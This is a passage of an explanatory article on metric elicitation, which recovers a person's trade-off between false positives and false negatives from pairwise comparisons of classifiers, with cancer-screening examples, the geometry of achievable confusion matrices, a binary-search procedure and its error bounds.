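# Metric elicitation: recovering a performance metric from comparisons between classifiers

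## What metric elicitation asks and what counts as an answer

Metric elicitation is a method for finding out how a person weighs one kind of classification error against another. A classifier is a rule, usually learned from data, that sorts cases into classes, such as scans into cancer and no cancer, or e-mail into spam and wanted mail. Its builder has to choose a performance metric, a function that scores classifiers, and that choice influences which errors the finished classifier will make more often. Metric elicitation infers the metric from the preferences of the person whose judgement should count, such as a doctor, by showing her two classifiers at a time and asking which she prefers. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2019) named the problem and first stated it formally in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, which they released as a preprint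 in 2018 and presented the following year at AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics.

A classifier with two classes can make two kinds of error, false positives (false alarms) and false negatives (missed cases). Past a certain point, its builder can reduce one only by accepting more of the other. *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, a set of course slides by Koyejo, compares a classifier with 50% false positives and 1% false negatives to one with 10% and 20%. The first looks better for cancer diagnosis, where a missed case can mean death, but the second looks better for predicting whether an offender will reoffend, since a false positive can keep someone in prison for too long.

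Experts often make such judgements, but few could state the trade-off as a number. In the doctoral thesis that grew out of the framework, *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications*, Hiranandani (2021) describes a doctor who knows the side effects of treating a healthy patient and the mortality that follows from leaving a sick one untreated. Hiranandani assumes that this knowledge amounts to a set of rewards and costs in the doctor's mind. A learning algorithm needs those figures, and without them builders tend to use a standard metric such as accuracy, the share of cases the classifier gets right.

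### The terms of the problem

Suppose that 1,000 people come for screening and 100 of them have cancer. Two classifiers are on offer:

| | Cancers found | Cancers missed | False alarms | Healthy people cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 80 | 20 | 90 | 810 |
| Classifier B | 90 | 10 | 180 | 720 |

Each row is a confusion matrix, the table of how often each true class receives each predicted class. Dividing the counts by 1,000 gives shares of the whole population. The true-positive share TP is 0.08 for A and 0.09 for B, and the true-negative share TN is 0.81 for A and 0.72 for B. The other two shares follow from these because the prevalence ζ, the share of the population in the positive class, is 0.1 whichever classifier the clinic uses. The missed share is ζ − TP, and the false-alarm share is 1 − ζ − TN. TP differs from what doctors call sensitivity, which divides by the number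 of sick people only and is 80% for A.

The conditional probability η(x) is the probability that someone with features x (age, scan, blood values) has cancer, so it varies from person to person, while prevalence is one number for the whole population. A might flag everyone whose η(x) exceeds some threshold, and B might do the same with a lower threshold.

A metric φ takes a confusion matrix and returns a score, with higher scores better. The simplest family is the linear metric, a weighted sum of the entries, which for two classes reduces to

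φ = m₁₁·TP + m₀₀·TN + a constant.

The weight m₁₁ is the gain when a sick person gets a positive result instead of a negative one, and m₀₀ is the gain when a healthy person gets a negative result instead of a positive one. Accuracy sets both weights to 1. Under accuracy, A scores 0.89 and B scores 0.81, while a rule that calls everybody healthy and finds no cancer scores 0.90. Few doctors would accept that ranking, and one who rejects it must weight the two gains differently.

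The oracle is whoever answers the questions. Hiranandani allows it to be a single expert, a panel, or an entire population of users, whose behaviour a company can observe through an A/B test, which gives some users one version of a product and the rest another. The theory assumes that the oracle answers by a fixed metric φ that nobody else knows and the oracle may be unable to write down. A comparison query presents two classifiers with confusion matrices C and C′, and the answer is 1 if φ(C) > φ(C′) and 0 otherwise.

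Hiranandani and colleagues define the problem as finding a metric φ̂ whose distance from the true φ is below some small number κ, using only answers to comparison queries and as few of them as possible. The number of comparisons a method needs is its query complexity. In a second version of the problem, closer to practice, the oracle compares matrices estimated from a finite sample, so sampling error matters. With 100 cancers in the sample, for example, the standard error of the 80% that A finds is about four percentage points.

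### One answer, one inequality

Suppose the doctor looks at the two classifiers and prefers B. If her metric is linear, then

0.09·m₁₁ + 0.72·m₀₀ > 0.08·m₁₁ + 0.81·m₀₀,

and collecting terms leaves 0.01·m₁₁ > 0.09·m₀₀, or m₁₁ > 9·m₀₀. In plain terms, B finds ten more cancers than A and raises ninety more false alarms, so a doctor who prefers B holds that one more cancer found outweighs nine more false alarms. Had she preferred A, the inequality would have pointed the other way. Neither answer tells us how far from nine her own figure lies.

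The same step works for any pair. If the doctor prefers the second of two classifiers, m₁₁ times the rise in TP exceeds m₀₀ times the rise in false alarms. The pair determines the number of extra false alarms per extra cancer found with which her ratio m₁₁/m₀₀ is compared. Suppose a third classifier finds 95 cancers with 360 false alarms. Compared with B, it finds five more cancers and raises 180 more false alarms, or 36 per extra cancer. If the doctor still prefers B, her ratio lies between 9 and 36, and a binary search can choose further pairs that keep halving the range. Stanford's lecture course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* gives the general form of the inequality for learning what people want from a robot's movements, where each comparison cuts the space of possible weights in two and rules out one side. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (Lopes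 de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten, 2026) uses it for classifiers that may answer with a set of classes instead of one. A preference between a precise classifier and a more cautious one then bounds the single parameter that describes how much imprecision the user will tolerate.

The inequality constrains only the ratio of the weights. Doubling both weights, or adding a constant to every score, changes no answer, so comparisons cannot reveal the weights' absolute size. A builder needs only the ratio. Flagging a person whose probability of cancer is η(x) brings an expected gain of η(x)·m₁₁ and gives up (1 − η(x))·m₀₀, so flagging is worthwhile when η(x) is at least m₀₀/(m₁₁ + m₀₀). At a ratio of nine, that threshold is 10%. The doctor's preference for B therefore implies that she would flag some people whose chance of having cancer is below 10%.

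All of this assumes that the metric is linear, so the exchange rate is the same for the first cancer found as for the last. Other common metrics, such as F1, are ratios of two weighted sums. With those, an answer still rules out some metrics, but there is no single fixed exchange rate for the answer to place above or below nine.

Only the ratio of the two weights matters, so Hiranandani and colleagues scale the weight vector to length one and write it as (cos θ, sin θ), which leaves only the angle θ unknown. A ratio of nine corresponds to a θ of about 0.11 radians. Their search stops when the interval that could contain θ is narrower than a tolerance ε, and the smallest tolerance in their experiments is 0.02 radians. If the true ratio is nine, an error of 0.02 radians in either direction gives a ratio between 7.6 and 11, which is close enough for most purposes.

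The angle is a much coarser measure at the extremes, and medicine has extreme cases. *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* reports that participants in an experiment on bowel screening by CT scan thought, on average, that 2,250 additional false positives were worth accepting for one additional cancer found, but only six for one additional polyp. An earlier study of mammography put the figure for cancer at 500. Every ratio above 50 corresponds to an angle below 0.02 radians, so a search that stops at that tolerance may fail to separate a doctor who would accept 50 false alarms per cancer from one who would accept 2,250. The first doctor should flag people whose probability of cancer is at least about 2%, and the second should start at about 0.04%. Where cancer is rare, many people can fall between those two thresholds.

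### Why comparisons and not scores

The doctor could instead grade each classifier out of 100, or state her exchange rate directly. Hiranandani and colleagues avoid such absolute judgements because, they say, people often give them inaccurately. They cite earlier research on learning from relative queries for this claim, but their paper doesn't test it on people. Scores are also harder to interpret than comparisons. If the doctor gives A 70 points and B 75, the five-point difference means little until we know how she uses the scale, but the order of the two stays the same if the scale is stretched or shifted. However, each comparison provides at most one bit of information, and an expert's time is expensive, so query complexity matters a lot in this literature.

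The oracle can also answer comparisons wrongly, especially when the two options score nearly the same. The framework's noise model allows wrong answers only when the two scores differ by less than a set amount. For example, if a doctor's true ratio is 10 and the weights are scaled to length one, B scores only about 0.001 higher than A, so she might well choose A by mistake. For a doctor with a ratio of 30, the gap is about 0.007. Whether real people err this way is an empirical question that the definition does not settle.

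The idea of inferring preferences from choices comes from economics, as Hiranandani and colleagues acknowledge. Paul Samuelson's 1938 work on consumer behaviour started the study of revealed preference, which infers what shoppers want from what they buy at given prices. Andreu Mas-Colell and Hal Varian developed it further, and Darius Braziunas and Craig Boutilier worked on computer methods that elicit a person's preferences by asking questions. The standard economic techniques do not apply directly to metric elicitation because confusion matrices are not bought at given prices. A more similar method is the discrete choice experiment used in health research, which asks people to choose between hypothetical tests. *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* explains that researchers can use these choices to estimate trade-offs in situations they cannot routinely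 observe. Such an experiment usually estimates the weights of a whole sample of respondents, whereas metric elicitation seeks the metric of one oracle and chooses each question based on the answers so far.

### Comparing classifiers and comparing matrices

Each classifier has exactly one confusion matrix on a given population, but many classifiers can share the same one. Two screening rules might both produce A's row in the table and yet miss a different twenty people. The framework treats them as interchangeable because it assumes that the oracle's preference depends only on the confusion matrix, so asking about two classifiers is the same as asking about their matrices. Hiranandani and colleagues explicitly exclude metrics that depend on how complex a model is or how easily people can interpret it.

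The assumption fails when people also care about money or speed, as Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation*. A clinic may choose the less accurate of two models because it costs less to run or returns results sooner. They add such attributes to the metric, each with its own weight. Cancer screening raises a deeper problem. In *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026) described the options in their choice experiment by false positives and false negatives, but also by deaths prevented and by overdiagnoses, the discovery of cancers that would never have done harm. A confusion matrix counts an overdiagnosed cancer as a true positive. Someone who worries about overdiagnosis could therefore prefer one of two classifiers with identical matrices, and no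 pair of weights m₁₁ and m₀₀ would reproduce that preference.

The ovarian screening study began with thirteen attributes of a screening test and asked 100 members of the target population which mattered most. False positives, false negatives, overdiagnosis and deaths from ovarian cancer ranked clearly highest, ahead of attributes such as the type of test or where it takes place. All four are measures of test performance, which is encouraging for a method that considers only performance, but a confusion matrix records only false positives and false negatives.

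The form of the question can help enforce the assumption. *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (2022) describes an interface that shows the user two confusion matrices side by side, each drawn as both a flow chart and a bar chart, with all figures out of 100 cases and a button marked "I prefer this one" under each. The screening example would appear as a choice between 8 cancers found with 9 false alarms and 9 cancers found with 18 false alarms. The user sees no running costs or waiting times to compare, though she may still imagine consequences that the charts leave out. In an A/B test, users respond to everything about the live product, including its speed, so their preference yields an inequality on the weights only if the two versions differ only in their errors.

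Hiranandani also restricts the questions to matrices from the feasible set, those that some classifier can achieve on the population at hand, so that the oracle can always judge actual classifiers instead of tables. A screening test that finds all 100 cancers with no false alarms would win every comparison, but nobody can build it if some sick and some healthy people have the same features. The pairs a doctor can usefully compare therefore depend on how well the available data separate the two groups.

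## Which confusion matrices a classifier can achieve

Hiranandani allows only questions about matrices from the feasible set, so whoever designs the questions has to know which matrices are in it. Suppose the clinic in the screening example wants to know whether a doctor would accept 20 extra false alarms for one more cancer found. The clinic could invent two matrices that differ by exactly that much, but it could not ask the question in an A/B test unless two working classifiers produced those matrices. The shape of the set also matters because the search for the doctor's ratio runs along its edge.

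With two classes, each confusion matrix is a point in a plane, with TP on the horizontal axis and TN on the vertical. In the clinic, where 100 of 1,000 people have cancer, classifier A lies at (0.08, 0.81) and classifier B at (0.09, 0.72).

### The shape of the set

No classifier can find more cancers or clear more healthy people than there are, so every point lies in a rectangle that runs from 0 to ζ horizontally and from 0 to 1 − ζ vertically. Two corners are always achievable, because flagging nobody gives (0, 0.9) and flagging everybody gives (0.1, 0). A perfect test would be at the top right corner, (0.1, 0.9).

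The feasible set is convex, meaning the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Hiranandani and colleagues prove this by randomising between classifiers. If the clinic tosses a fair coin for each patient and applies A on heads and B on tails, it finds 85 cancers and raises 135 false alarms on average, which is the midpoint between A and B. Varying the coin's bias gives the other points on the line. Randomising between the two constant rules gives the diagonal between their corners. For example, flagging a random 30% of people gives the point (0.03, 0.63).

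The set is also unchanged by a half-turn about the centre of the rectangle. If the clinic reverses all of A's answers, it finds the 20 cancers that A missed and clears the 90 healthy people whom A flagged, which gives (0.02, 0.09). In general, reversing a classifier moves it from (TP, TN) to the opposite point, (ζ − TP, 1 − ζ − TN). The half-turn therefore maps the upper edge of the set, above the diagonal, onto the lower edge, below it, which is made up of the worst possible classifiers. The lower edge is useful for metrics such as F1.

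### Why the upper edge consists of thresholds

Suppose the clinic can recall exactly 170 people for further tests. Replacing a healthy person on the recall list with a sick one finds one more cancer and raises one fewer false alarm, so TP and TN both rise by 0.001. All classifiers that flag 170 people therefore lie on one line with slope 1, and the best of them is the farthest up that line. It recalls the 170 people with the highest conditional probability η(x). Hiranandani and colleagues repeat this argument for every list size, from nobody to everybody, which traces the whole upper edge. Each point on it belongs to a classifier that flags a person when η(x) is at least some threshold t. Filling the list from the bottom of the ranking instead traces the lower edge.

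Classifier A flags 170 people, so it lies on the boundary only if they are the 170 most likely to be positive. Classifiers inside the boundary don't use all the information in the data. They need no separate description because, as *Consistent Classification with Generalized Metrics* (2019) points out, every achievable matrix is a mixture of two matrices on the boundary.

Which threshold is best depends on the doctor's weights. The previous section found the answer by asking when it pays to flag a single person, and a walk along the edge gives the same answer along with the slope of the edge. Let f(z) be the density of η(x) in the population, so that f(z)·dz is the share of people whose probability of cancer lies between z and z + dz. A threshold t then gives

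TP(t) = ∫ z·f(z) dz, taken from t to 1,

TN(t) = ∫ (1 − z)·f(z) dz, taken from 0 to t.

Raise the threshold slightly, from t to t + dt. The classifier stops flagging a share f(t)·dt of the population, and a fraction t of those people have cancer. TP falls by t·f(t)·dt and TN rises by (1 − t)·f(t)·dt, so the score m₁₁·TP + m₀₀·TN changes by

[m₀₀·(1 − t) − m₁₁·t]·f(t)·dt.

With positive weights, the bracket is positive for small t and negative for large t. The score peaks where it equals zero, at

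t* = m₀₀/(m₁₁ + m₀₀).

If the two weights have opposite signs, no interior threshold is best. For example, someone who values cancers found and also prefers false alarms to correct clearances does best by flagging everybody. If both weights are negative, the best matrix lies on the lower edge.

### One ratio, one line, one point, one threshold

All matrices to which the doctor gives the same score c lie on the line m₁₁·TP + m₀₀·TN = c, whose slope is −m₁₁/m₀₀. Raising c moves the line up and to the right without changing its slope. At the highest c for which the line still meets the feasible set, it is tangent to the set's boundary. The point of contact is the matrix of her Bayes-optimal classifier, the one that scores highest on her metric among all possible classifiers.

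The slope of the edge follows from the two small changes above. At threshold t, TN falls by (1 − t)/t units for every unit that TP rises. At a threshold of 10%, (1 − t)/t is nine, so the tangent for a ratio of nine touches the edge there. A doctor with that ratio gains nothing by moving the threshold a little in either direction, because detecting one more cancer adds nine false alarms, exactly as many as she would accept for it.

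Each weight ratio thus has one tangent line, which touches the edge at the point for one threshold. A builder who knows the ratio can compute the threshold and obtain the classifier. Metric elicitation instead works from the doctor's preferences back to the ratio. If we can find the point on the edge that she likes best by asking her questions, the slope of the tangent there is her ratio, and she never has to state it. A binary search can find the point because the edge is a curve with a single parameter.

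### A worked example

Hiranandani and colleagues illustrate the geometry with an artificial population. Each case has one feature x, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the probability that the case is positive is

η(x) = 1/(1 + e^(ax)).

Cases on the left tend to be positive and cases on the right negative. The number a controls how sharply the classes divide, and ζ is ½ whatever its value. Since η falls as x rises, a threshold on η amounts to a cut-off x′, with everything to its left flagged. Solving η(x′) = m₀₀/(m₁₁ + m₀₀) gives

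x′ = (1/a)·ln(m₁₁/m₀₀),

or the nearer end of the interval if that value falls outside it. Integrating η to the left of x′ gives TP, and integrating 1 − η to the right gives TN. For a = 5, the value they use in their experiments, the formulas yield these points:

| Ratio m₁₁/m₀₀ | Best threshold on η | Cut-off x′ | TP | TN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 0.90 | −0.44 | 0.270 | 0.490 |
| 1/3 | 0.75 | −0.22 | 0.362 | 0.472 |
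| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.431 | 0.431 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.472 | 0.362 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.490 | 0.270 |

The classifier in the middle row has the highest accuracy, at 86%. Someone with a ratio of nine gives it a score of 9 × 0.431 + 0.431 ≈ 4.31 and the classifier in the bottom row a score of 4.68. She would also prefer flagging everybody, which scores 4.50, to using the middle classifier.

As a grows, the classes become separable and the upper edge moves towards the corner (½, ½), which represents perfect classification. In the limit, the whole rectangle is achievable. As a shrinks towards zero, every case's probability of being positive approaches one half and the achievable set shrinks to the diagonal, so no classifier does better than flagging cases at random.

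Both extremes are bad for elicitation. If a perfect classifier exists, it is the best choice for every positive ratio, so the doctor's choice doesn't reveal her ratio. Even when classifiers are only close to perfect, the options are hard to tell apart. With weights scaled to length one, a person with a ratio of nine scores her best classifier about 0.041 above the most accurate one when a = 5, but only 0.004 above it when a = 50. Under the framework's noise model, the second comparison is far more likely to fall in the range where she may answer wrongly.

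When the classes barely separate, a constant rule is best for most ratios. At a = 0.5, η(x) ranges only from about 0.38 to 0.62, so flagging everybody is best for any ratio above 1.65. A doctor who would accept nine false alarms per cancer and one who would accept 2,250 would therefore both prefer to flag everybody.

### The ROC curve in other coordinates

Rescaling both axes and reversing the TN axis turns the upper edge of the feasible set into the ROC curve of η. A ROC curve plots the true-positive rate, TP/ζ, against the false-positive rate, 1 − TN/(1 − ζ), as a classifier's threshold varies. A model's ROC curve matches that of η only if the model ranks cases in the same order as η does, and otherwise falls below it at some point.

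Tangent lines also have a counterpart there. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, draw "iso-performance lines" through ROC points with equal expected cost. In the notation used here, their slope is

(m₀₀/m₁₁)·(1 − ζ)/ζ.

For a doctor with a ratio of nine and a prevalence of 10%, this slope is 1. Classifier A has a false-positive rate of 10% and a true-positive rate of 80%, and B has 20% and 90%, so both lie on the same line and she is indifferent between them, as the inequality in the previous section implied. If only 1% of people had cancer, her lines in the ROC plot would have a slope of 11. Their slope in the (TP, TN) plane would still be −9, because prevalence affects which points are achievable but not how she trades true positives against true negatives. This makes the (TP, TN) plane more convenient for finding her weights.

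Provost and Fawcett start with a finite collection of trained classifiers and take the convex hull of their ROC points, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. A classifier below the upper border of the hull can't be optimal under any costs or prevalence. Any point between two classifiers on that border can be achieved by flipping a weighted coin to choose which one to use for each example. The feasible set extends this construction to every possible classifier on the population.

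### When the edge has corners and flat stretches

The correspondence between ratios and points depends on an assumption about the population. Let g(t) be the share of people whose η(x) is at least t. Hiranandani and colleagues assume that g is continuous and strictly decreasing as t goes from 0 to 1. This means that no nonzero share of people have exactly the same probability, and that no range of probabilities is empty.

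A gap creates a corner on the edge of the set. Every threshold inside the gap flags the same people, so all the corresponding weight ratios have the same best classifier. A clump creates a flat stretch of the edge, because moving the threshold past it adds the whole group at once. Randomising within the group gives the matrices on the straight line between the ones before and after the move, and all points on that line tie for best at one particular weight ratio. If there are no gaps or clumps, the edge curves everywhere, each tangent touches it at one point, and the two constant rules are the only corners of the set.

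The artificial population above does not quite satisfy the assumption. At a = 5, nobody has a probability below about 0.7% or above 99.3%, so all ratios above 148 give the same rule, which flags everybody. This has little effect on the experiments, since a search with a tolerance of 0.02 radians can't reliably separate ratios above 50.

A test that sorts people into a few risk groups violates the assumption much more severely. Suppose the clinic's scan has only three possible results:

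| Result | People | Cancers | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Medium risk | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| Low risk | 700 | 10 | 1.4% |

The upper edge now consists of three straight segments. Flagging the high-risk and medium-risk groups is the best policy for any ratio between about 5.7 and 69, so doctors with ratios of 9 and 50 pick the same point on the edge. *Consistent Multiclass Algorithms for Complex Metrics and Constraints* (Narasimhan, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar illustration in which η takes three values. When η is discrete like this, points in the middle of a segment are never the only optimum of a linear metric, whereas with continuous η each optimum is unique.

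If the clinic only wants to choose a policy for this scan, it can ignore the difference between the two doctors. Provost and Fawcett see this insensitivity as an advantage, because someone who knows the costs only roughly can still pick the right classifier. But if the clinic wants a metric that it can reuse with a better scan next year, it has lost information. It could recover some by asking the doctors to compare points inside the set. For example, one achievable policy finds 85 cancers with 300 false alarms, and another finds 90 with 400. The exchange rate between them is 20 extra false alarms per extra cancer found, so the two doctors would choose differently. However, a sensible clinic would use neither policy, because flagging the high-risk and medium-risk groups finds 90 cancers with 210 false alarms.

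Real datasets always violate the assumption, however smooth the population behind them. A sample of n cases allows at most n + 1 threshold classifiers. Each time the threshold passes one more case, the estimated matrix moves by 1/n, to the right if the case is positive and down if it is negative. The edge becomes a staircase, and many weightings have the same best step. The true η is also unknown, so a builder has to rank the cases by an estimate, and errors in the ranking can dent the staircase. As the threshold moves in one direction, the doctor's score can then fall and recover instead of rising to a single peak. Her answers may therefore seem to contradict each other even though she made no mistake.

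Hiranandani and colleagues tried to recover 28 known linear metrics to within 0.02 radians on two real datasets, using a simulated oracle. The search missed more than half of the metrics on a dataset of 19,020 cases and 79% on a breast cancer dataset of 569. They explain that the search gets stuck at the closest matrix the sample can achieve, which may not be close enough to the true optimum. A larger sample makes the gaps between achievable matrices smaller, but setting a tolerance finer than those gaps doesn't improve the result.

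Data cannot settle whether the population itself is free of clumps. Singh and Khim (2021), in *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy*, call the usual form of the continuity assumption "empirically unverifiable" and work out what remains true without it. A threshold on η is still optimal for any metric that never penalises correcting an error, but the classifier may have to decide at random for cases exactly at the threshold. *Online Classification with Complex Metrics* (2016) had already suggested this from simulations. For example, if everyone has the same η and the metric is TP × TN, a rule without randomness must flag everybody or nobody and scores zero either way, while flagging each person with probability one half is optimal. Linear metrics never require randomness, because an end of a flat stretch always scores at least as well as its middle. With these metrics, the best classifier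 is still easy to find when there is a clump or a gap, but it no longer determines the doctor's ratio unambiguously.

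## Recovering a linear metric by binary search

On an edge without gaps or clumps, the doctor's favourite point determines her ratio. The clinic can find that point by comparisons if her score keeps rising until that point and keeps falling after it. If the edge had a second, lower peak, a search that always moved towards the better of two neighbouring points could stop there. Hiranandani and colleagues therefore first prove that there is only one peak.

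### Why there is only one peak

The proof applies to any metric that rises with both TP and TN and is quasiconcave, meaning that for any score c, the matrices scoring at least c form a convex set. A linear metric qualifies because these matrices lie on one side of a straight line. Ratios such as F1 also qualify.

Suppose the points R, S and T lie in that order along the upper edge, and R and T both score at least c. Because the metric is quasiconcave, every point on the straight line from R to T also scores at least c. The feasible set is convex, so its edge bulges outwards and S lies above and to the right of some point on that line. S therefore has more true positives and more true negatives than a matrix that scores at least c, so S must also score at least c. This means the score can't fall and then rise again along the edge, so it has only one peak.

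### Five points and four comparisons

Each angle θ from 0 to π/2 stands for one weight ratio and so for one point on the upper edge. At θ = 0 the best classifier flags everybody, and at π/2 it flags nobody. The search starts with this whole interval and repeats the following round:

1. Divide the current interval into four equal parts, which gives five angles θ₁ to θ₅.
2. For each angle, work out the best threshold on η(x) and the confusion matrix it produces.
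3. Ask the oracle to compare each matrix with its neighbour, which takes four comparisons.
4. Keep half of the interval. If the oracle likes θ₁ or θ₂ best, keep θ₁ to θ₃. If she likes θ₃ best, keep θ₂ to θ₄. If she likes θ₄ or θ₅ best, keep θ₃ to θ₅.

The search stops once the interval is no wider than the tolerance ε. The interval's midpoint is the estimate of θ, and the weights are (cos θ, sin θ).

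The appendix of *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* gives the same procedure with thresholds between 0 and 1 in place of angles. A linear metric's best threshold is m₀₀/(m₁₁ + m₀₀), so both versions search for the same quantity on different scales.

The oracle can also judge the middle of three neighbouring points to be worse than both others. This is impossible with a single-peaked score, but the staircase edge of a finite sample can produce it. Hiranandani and colleagues then treat the three scores as rising with the angle so that the search can continue. This direction is a convention and carries no information about the oracle.

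The procedure also assumes that the oracle prefers correct answers to errors. One extra comparison between the most accurate classifier and its exact reverse can check this. If she prefers the reverse, the search for her best matrix moves to the lower edge.

### A search by hand

Take the artificial population from the previous section with a = 5, and a doctor whose hidden ratio is nine, which corresponds to an angle of 0.111. In the first round she compares these five classifiers:

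| Angle | Best for a ratio of | TP | TN | Her score, 9·TP + TN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit (flag everybody) | 0.500 | 0 | 4.50 |
| 0.393 | 2.41 | 0.466 | 0.378 | 4.57 |
| 0.785 | 1 | 0.431 | 0.431 | 4.31 |
| 1.178 | 0.41 | 0.378 | 0.466 | 3.87 |
| 1.571 | 0 (flag nobody) | 0 | 0.500 | 0.50 |

She likes the one at 0.393 best, so the search keeps the interval from 0 to 0.785. The remaining rounds go the same way:

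| Round | Interval at the start | Angle she likes best | Interval kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1.571 | 0.393 | 0 to 0.785 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.785 | 0.196 | 0 to 0.393 |
| 3 | 0 to 0.393 | 0.098 | 0 to 0.196 |
| 4 | 0 to 0.196 | 0.098 | 0.049 to 0.147 |
| 5 | 0.049 to 0.147 | 0.123 | 0.098 to 0.147 |

After five rounds and 20 comparisons, the interval is 0.049 wide, just under a tolerance of 0.05. Its midpoint is 0.123, which gives a ratio of 8.1 instead of 9.

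In the fifth round, the classifiers at 0.098 and 0.123 are almost tied. Their scores differ by about 0.00001 when the weights are scaled to length one, so the doctor could easily choose the wrong one. The search would then keep 0.074 to 0.123 and report a ratio of 10.2, which is about as good an estimate. The three intervals that a round can keep overlap, so when the best point lies between two neighbours, either answer to that comparison keeps the range between them. Harmful mistakes occur when the two points being compared are on the same side of the best point.

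### How many comparisons the search needs

Each round halves the interval, so reaching a tolerance of ε takes log₂(π/(2ε)) rounds, rounded up. With four comparisons per round, a tolerance of 0.02 takes seven rounds, or 28 comparisons, and a tolerance of 0.001 takes 11 rounds, or 44 comparisons. The query complexity, or number of comparisons needed, is therefore O(log 1/ε).

Hiranandani and colleagues also show that no method can improve on this rate. The range of angles can be divided into bins of width ε, and the best point could be in any of them. Each answer is binary, so k answers can distinguish at most 2ᵏ bins. At a tolerance of 0.05 there are 32 bins, which require at least five answers.

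The search above used 20 comparisons. This count grows in the same way as the lower bound but is four times as high. If the oracle makes no mistakes, half of the comparisons are redundant. The clinic can first ask the doctor to compare θ₂ and θ₃, and keep the lower half of the interval if she prefers θ₂. Otherwise it asks her to compare θ₃ and θ₄, and keeps the middle half if she prefers θ₃ or the upper half if she prefers θ₄. This takes at most ten comparisons, and seven for the doctor above. Comparisons with the two end points are useful only for exposing inconsistent answers.

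### Wrong answers near a tie

The noise model allows the oracle to answer wrongly when two classifiers' scores differ by less than ε_Ω. The error these wrong answers can cause in the search depends on how flat the oracle's score is around its peak.

Let t* be the doctor's best threshold and consider another one a distance d below it. The lower threshold also flags the people whose η lies between t* − d and t*, and each of them costs her (m₁₁ + m₀₀)·(t* − η) in score. The total cost depends on how many people are in that band. Hiranandani and colleagues assume that a band of width ν on either side of t* holds at least k₀·ν and at most k₁·ν of the population. At least k₀·d/2 of the population is then further than k₀·d/(2k₁) from t*. Weights of length one add up to at least 1, so the total loss is at least

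k₀²·d²/(4k₁).

If the oracle can err only when this loss is below ε_Ω, then d is less than (2/k₀)·√(k₁·ε_Ω). Their bound for the recovered weights follows. Each weight differs from the true one by at most

√2·ε + (2/k₀)·√(2·k₁·ε_Ω).

The first term is the width at which the search stops, multiplied by √2 to convert a threshold into weights. More comparisons make it as small as the clinic likes. The second term comes from the oracle's mistakes, and more comparisons don't reduce it. It contains a square root because the loss near the peak grows with the square of the distance from it, so a small uncertainty about scores allows a much larger uncertainty about the threshold. The second term is also larger when k₀ is small, because with few people near the threshold, moving the threshold hardly changes the matrix.

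For an oracle with equal weights in the artificial population, k₀ is 0.40 and k₁ is about 0.41. Suppose ε_Ω is 0.001, so she may confuse two classifiers that differ by one correct decision in a thousand. At a tolerance of 0.02, the first term is 0.03 and the second is 0.14. The true ratio of her weights is 1, but the bound guarantees only that the recovered ratio is between roughly 0.6 and 1.6. If ε_Ω is 0.01, the second term alone is about 0.5, while each weight is 0.71. These are worst cases, and the actual error may be much smaller, but a finer tolerance helps little if the oracle cannot distinguish between close classifiers.

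### Tests with simulated oracles

Hiranandani and colleagues tested the search with a program that answered according to a known metric. They tried four metrics with positive weights and four with negative weights on the artificial population, using a tolerance of 0.02 radians. The search recovered both weights to two decimal places in six of the eight cases and missed one weight by 0.01 in the other two. This confirms that the procedure works as proved when the matrices are exact and the oracle never errs.

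In the tests on real data from the previous section, they had to estimate η(x). They split each dataset in two, fitted a logistic regression on one part and computed the confusion matrices on the other. The regression was regularised, which means that a penalty keeps its coefficients small, and they tried two values of the regularisation constant λ. The 28 metrics had angles five degrees apart, half of them with positive weights and half with negative ones. The table gives the share that the search failed to recover to within the tolerance:

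| Tolerance (radians) | MAGIC, λ = 10 | MAGIC, λ = 1 | Breast Cancer, λ = 10 | Breast Cancer, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 57% | 54% | 79% | 79% |
| 0.05 | 14% | 36% | 43% | 64% |
| 0.08 | 7% | 14% | 21% | 57% |
| 0.11 | 0% | 7% | 7% | 43% |

In every row, the method does better on MAGIC (19,020 cases) than on the much smaller Breast Cancer dataset. The results also depend heavily on the tolerance. With λ = 10, no failures remain on MAGIC once the tolerance reaches 0.11 radians. An error of that size is modest for an oracle with equal weights, since the recovered ratio would be between about 0.8 and 1.25. For a doctor with a ratio of nine, the same error could give any ratio above 4.5.

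The search can get stuck on the staircase edge of a finite sample, as the previous section explained, and chance also moves the peak. Suppose a test sample has 10,000 cases with η spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the oracle weighs both classes equally, so her best threshold is 0.50. An error of 0.02 radians corresponds to a threshold of 0.51. This move changes the decision for about 100 cases and should lose one correct answer on average, but chance typically shifts that figure by ten in either direction, so 0.51 looks better than 0.50 almost half the time. At 0.11 radians, the threshold is about 0.555, the expected loss is 30 correct answers, and the typical shift is only about 23. A smaller sample makes this worse, because the expected loss shrinks in proportion to the sample size, while the typical shift shrinks only with its square root.

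The estimated probabilities are another source of error. The search calculates the ratio from the threshold of the best classifier, which gives the right answer only if the model's probabilities are correct. Suppose a model assigns a 20% chance of cancer to people whose real chance is 10%. A doctor with a ratio of nine will prefer the classifier with a threshold of 0.2, and the search will return a ratio of four. Hiranandani proves that the error in the confusion matrices is at most proportional to the largest error in the estimate of η, and assumes that the estimation error vanishes as the sample grows. With a fixed sample some error remains, which may partly explain why the two settings of λ give such different results on the same cases.

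### One comparison per halving

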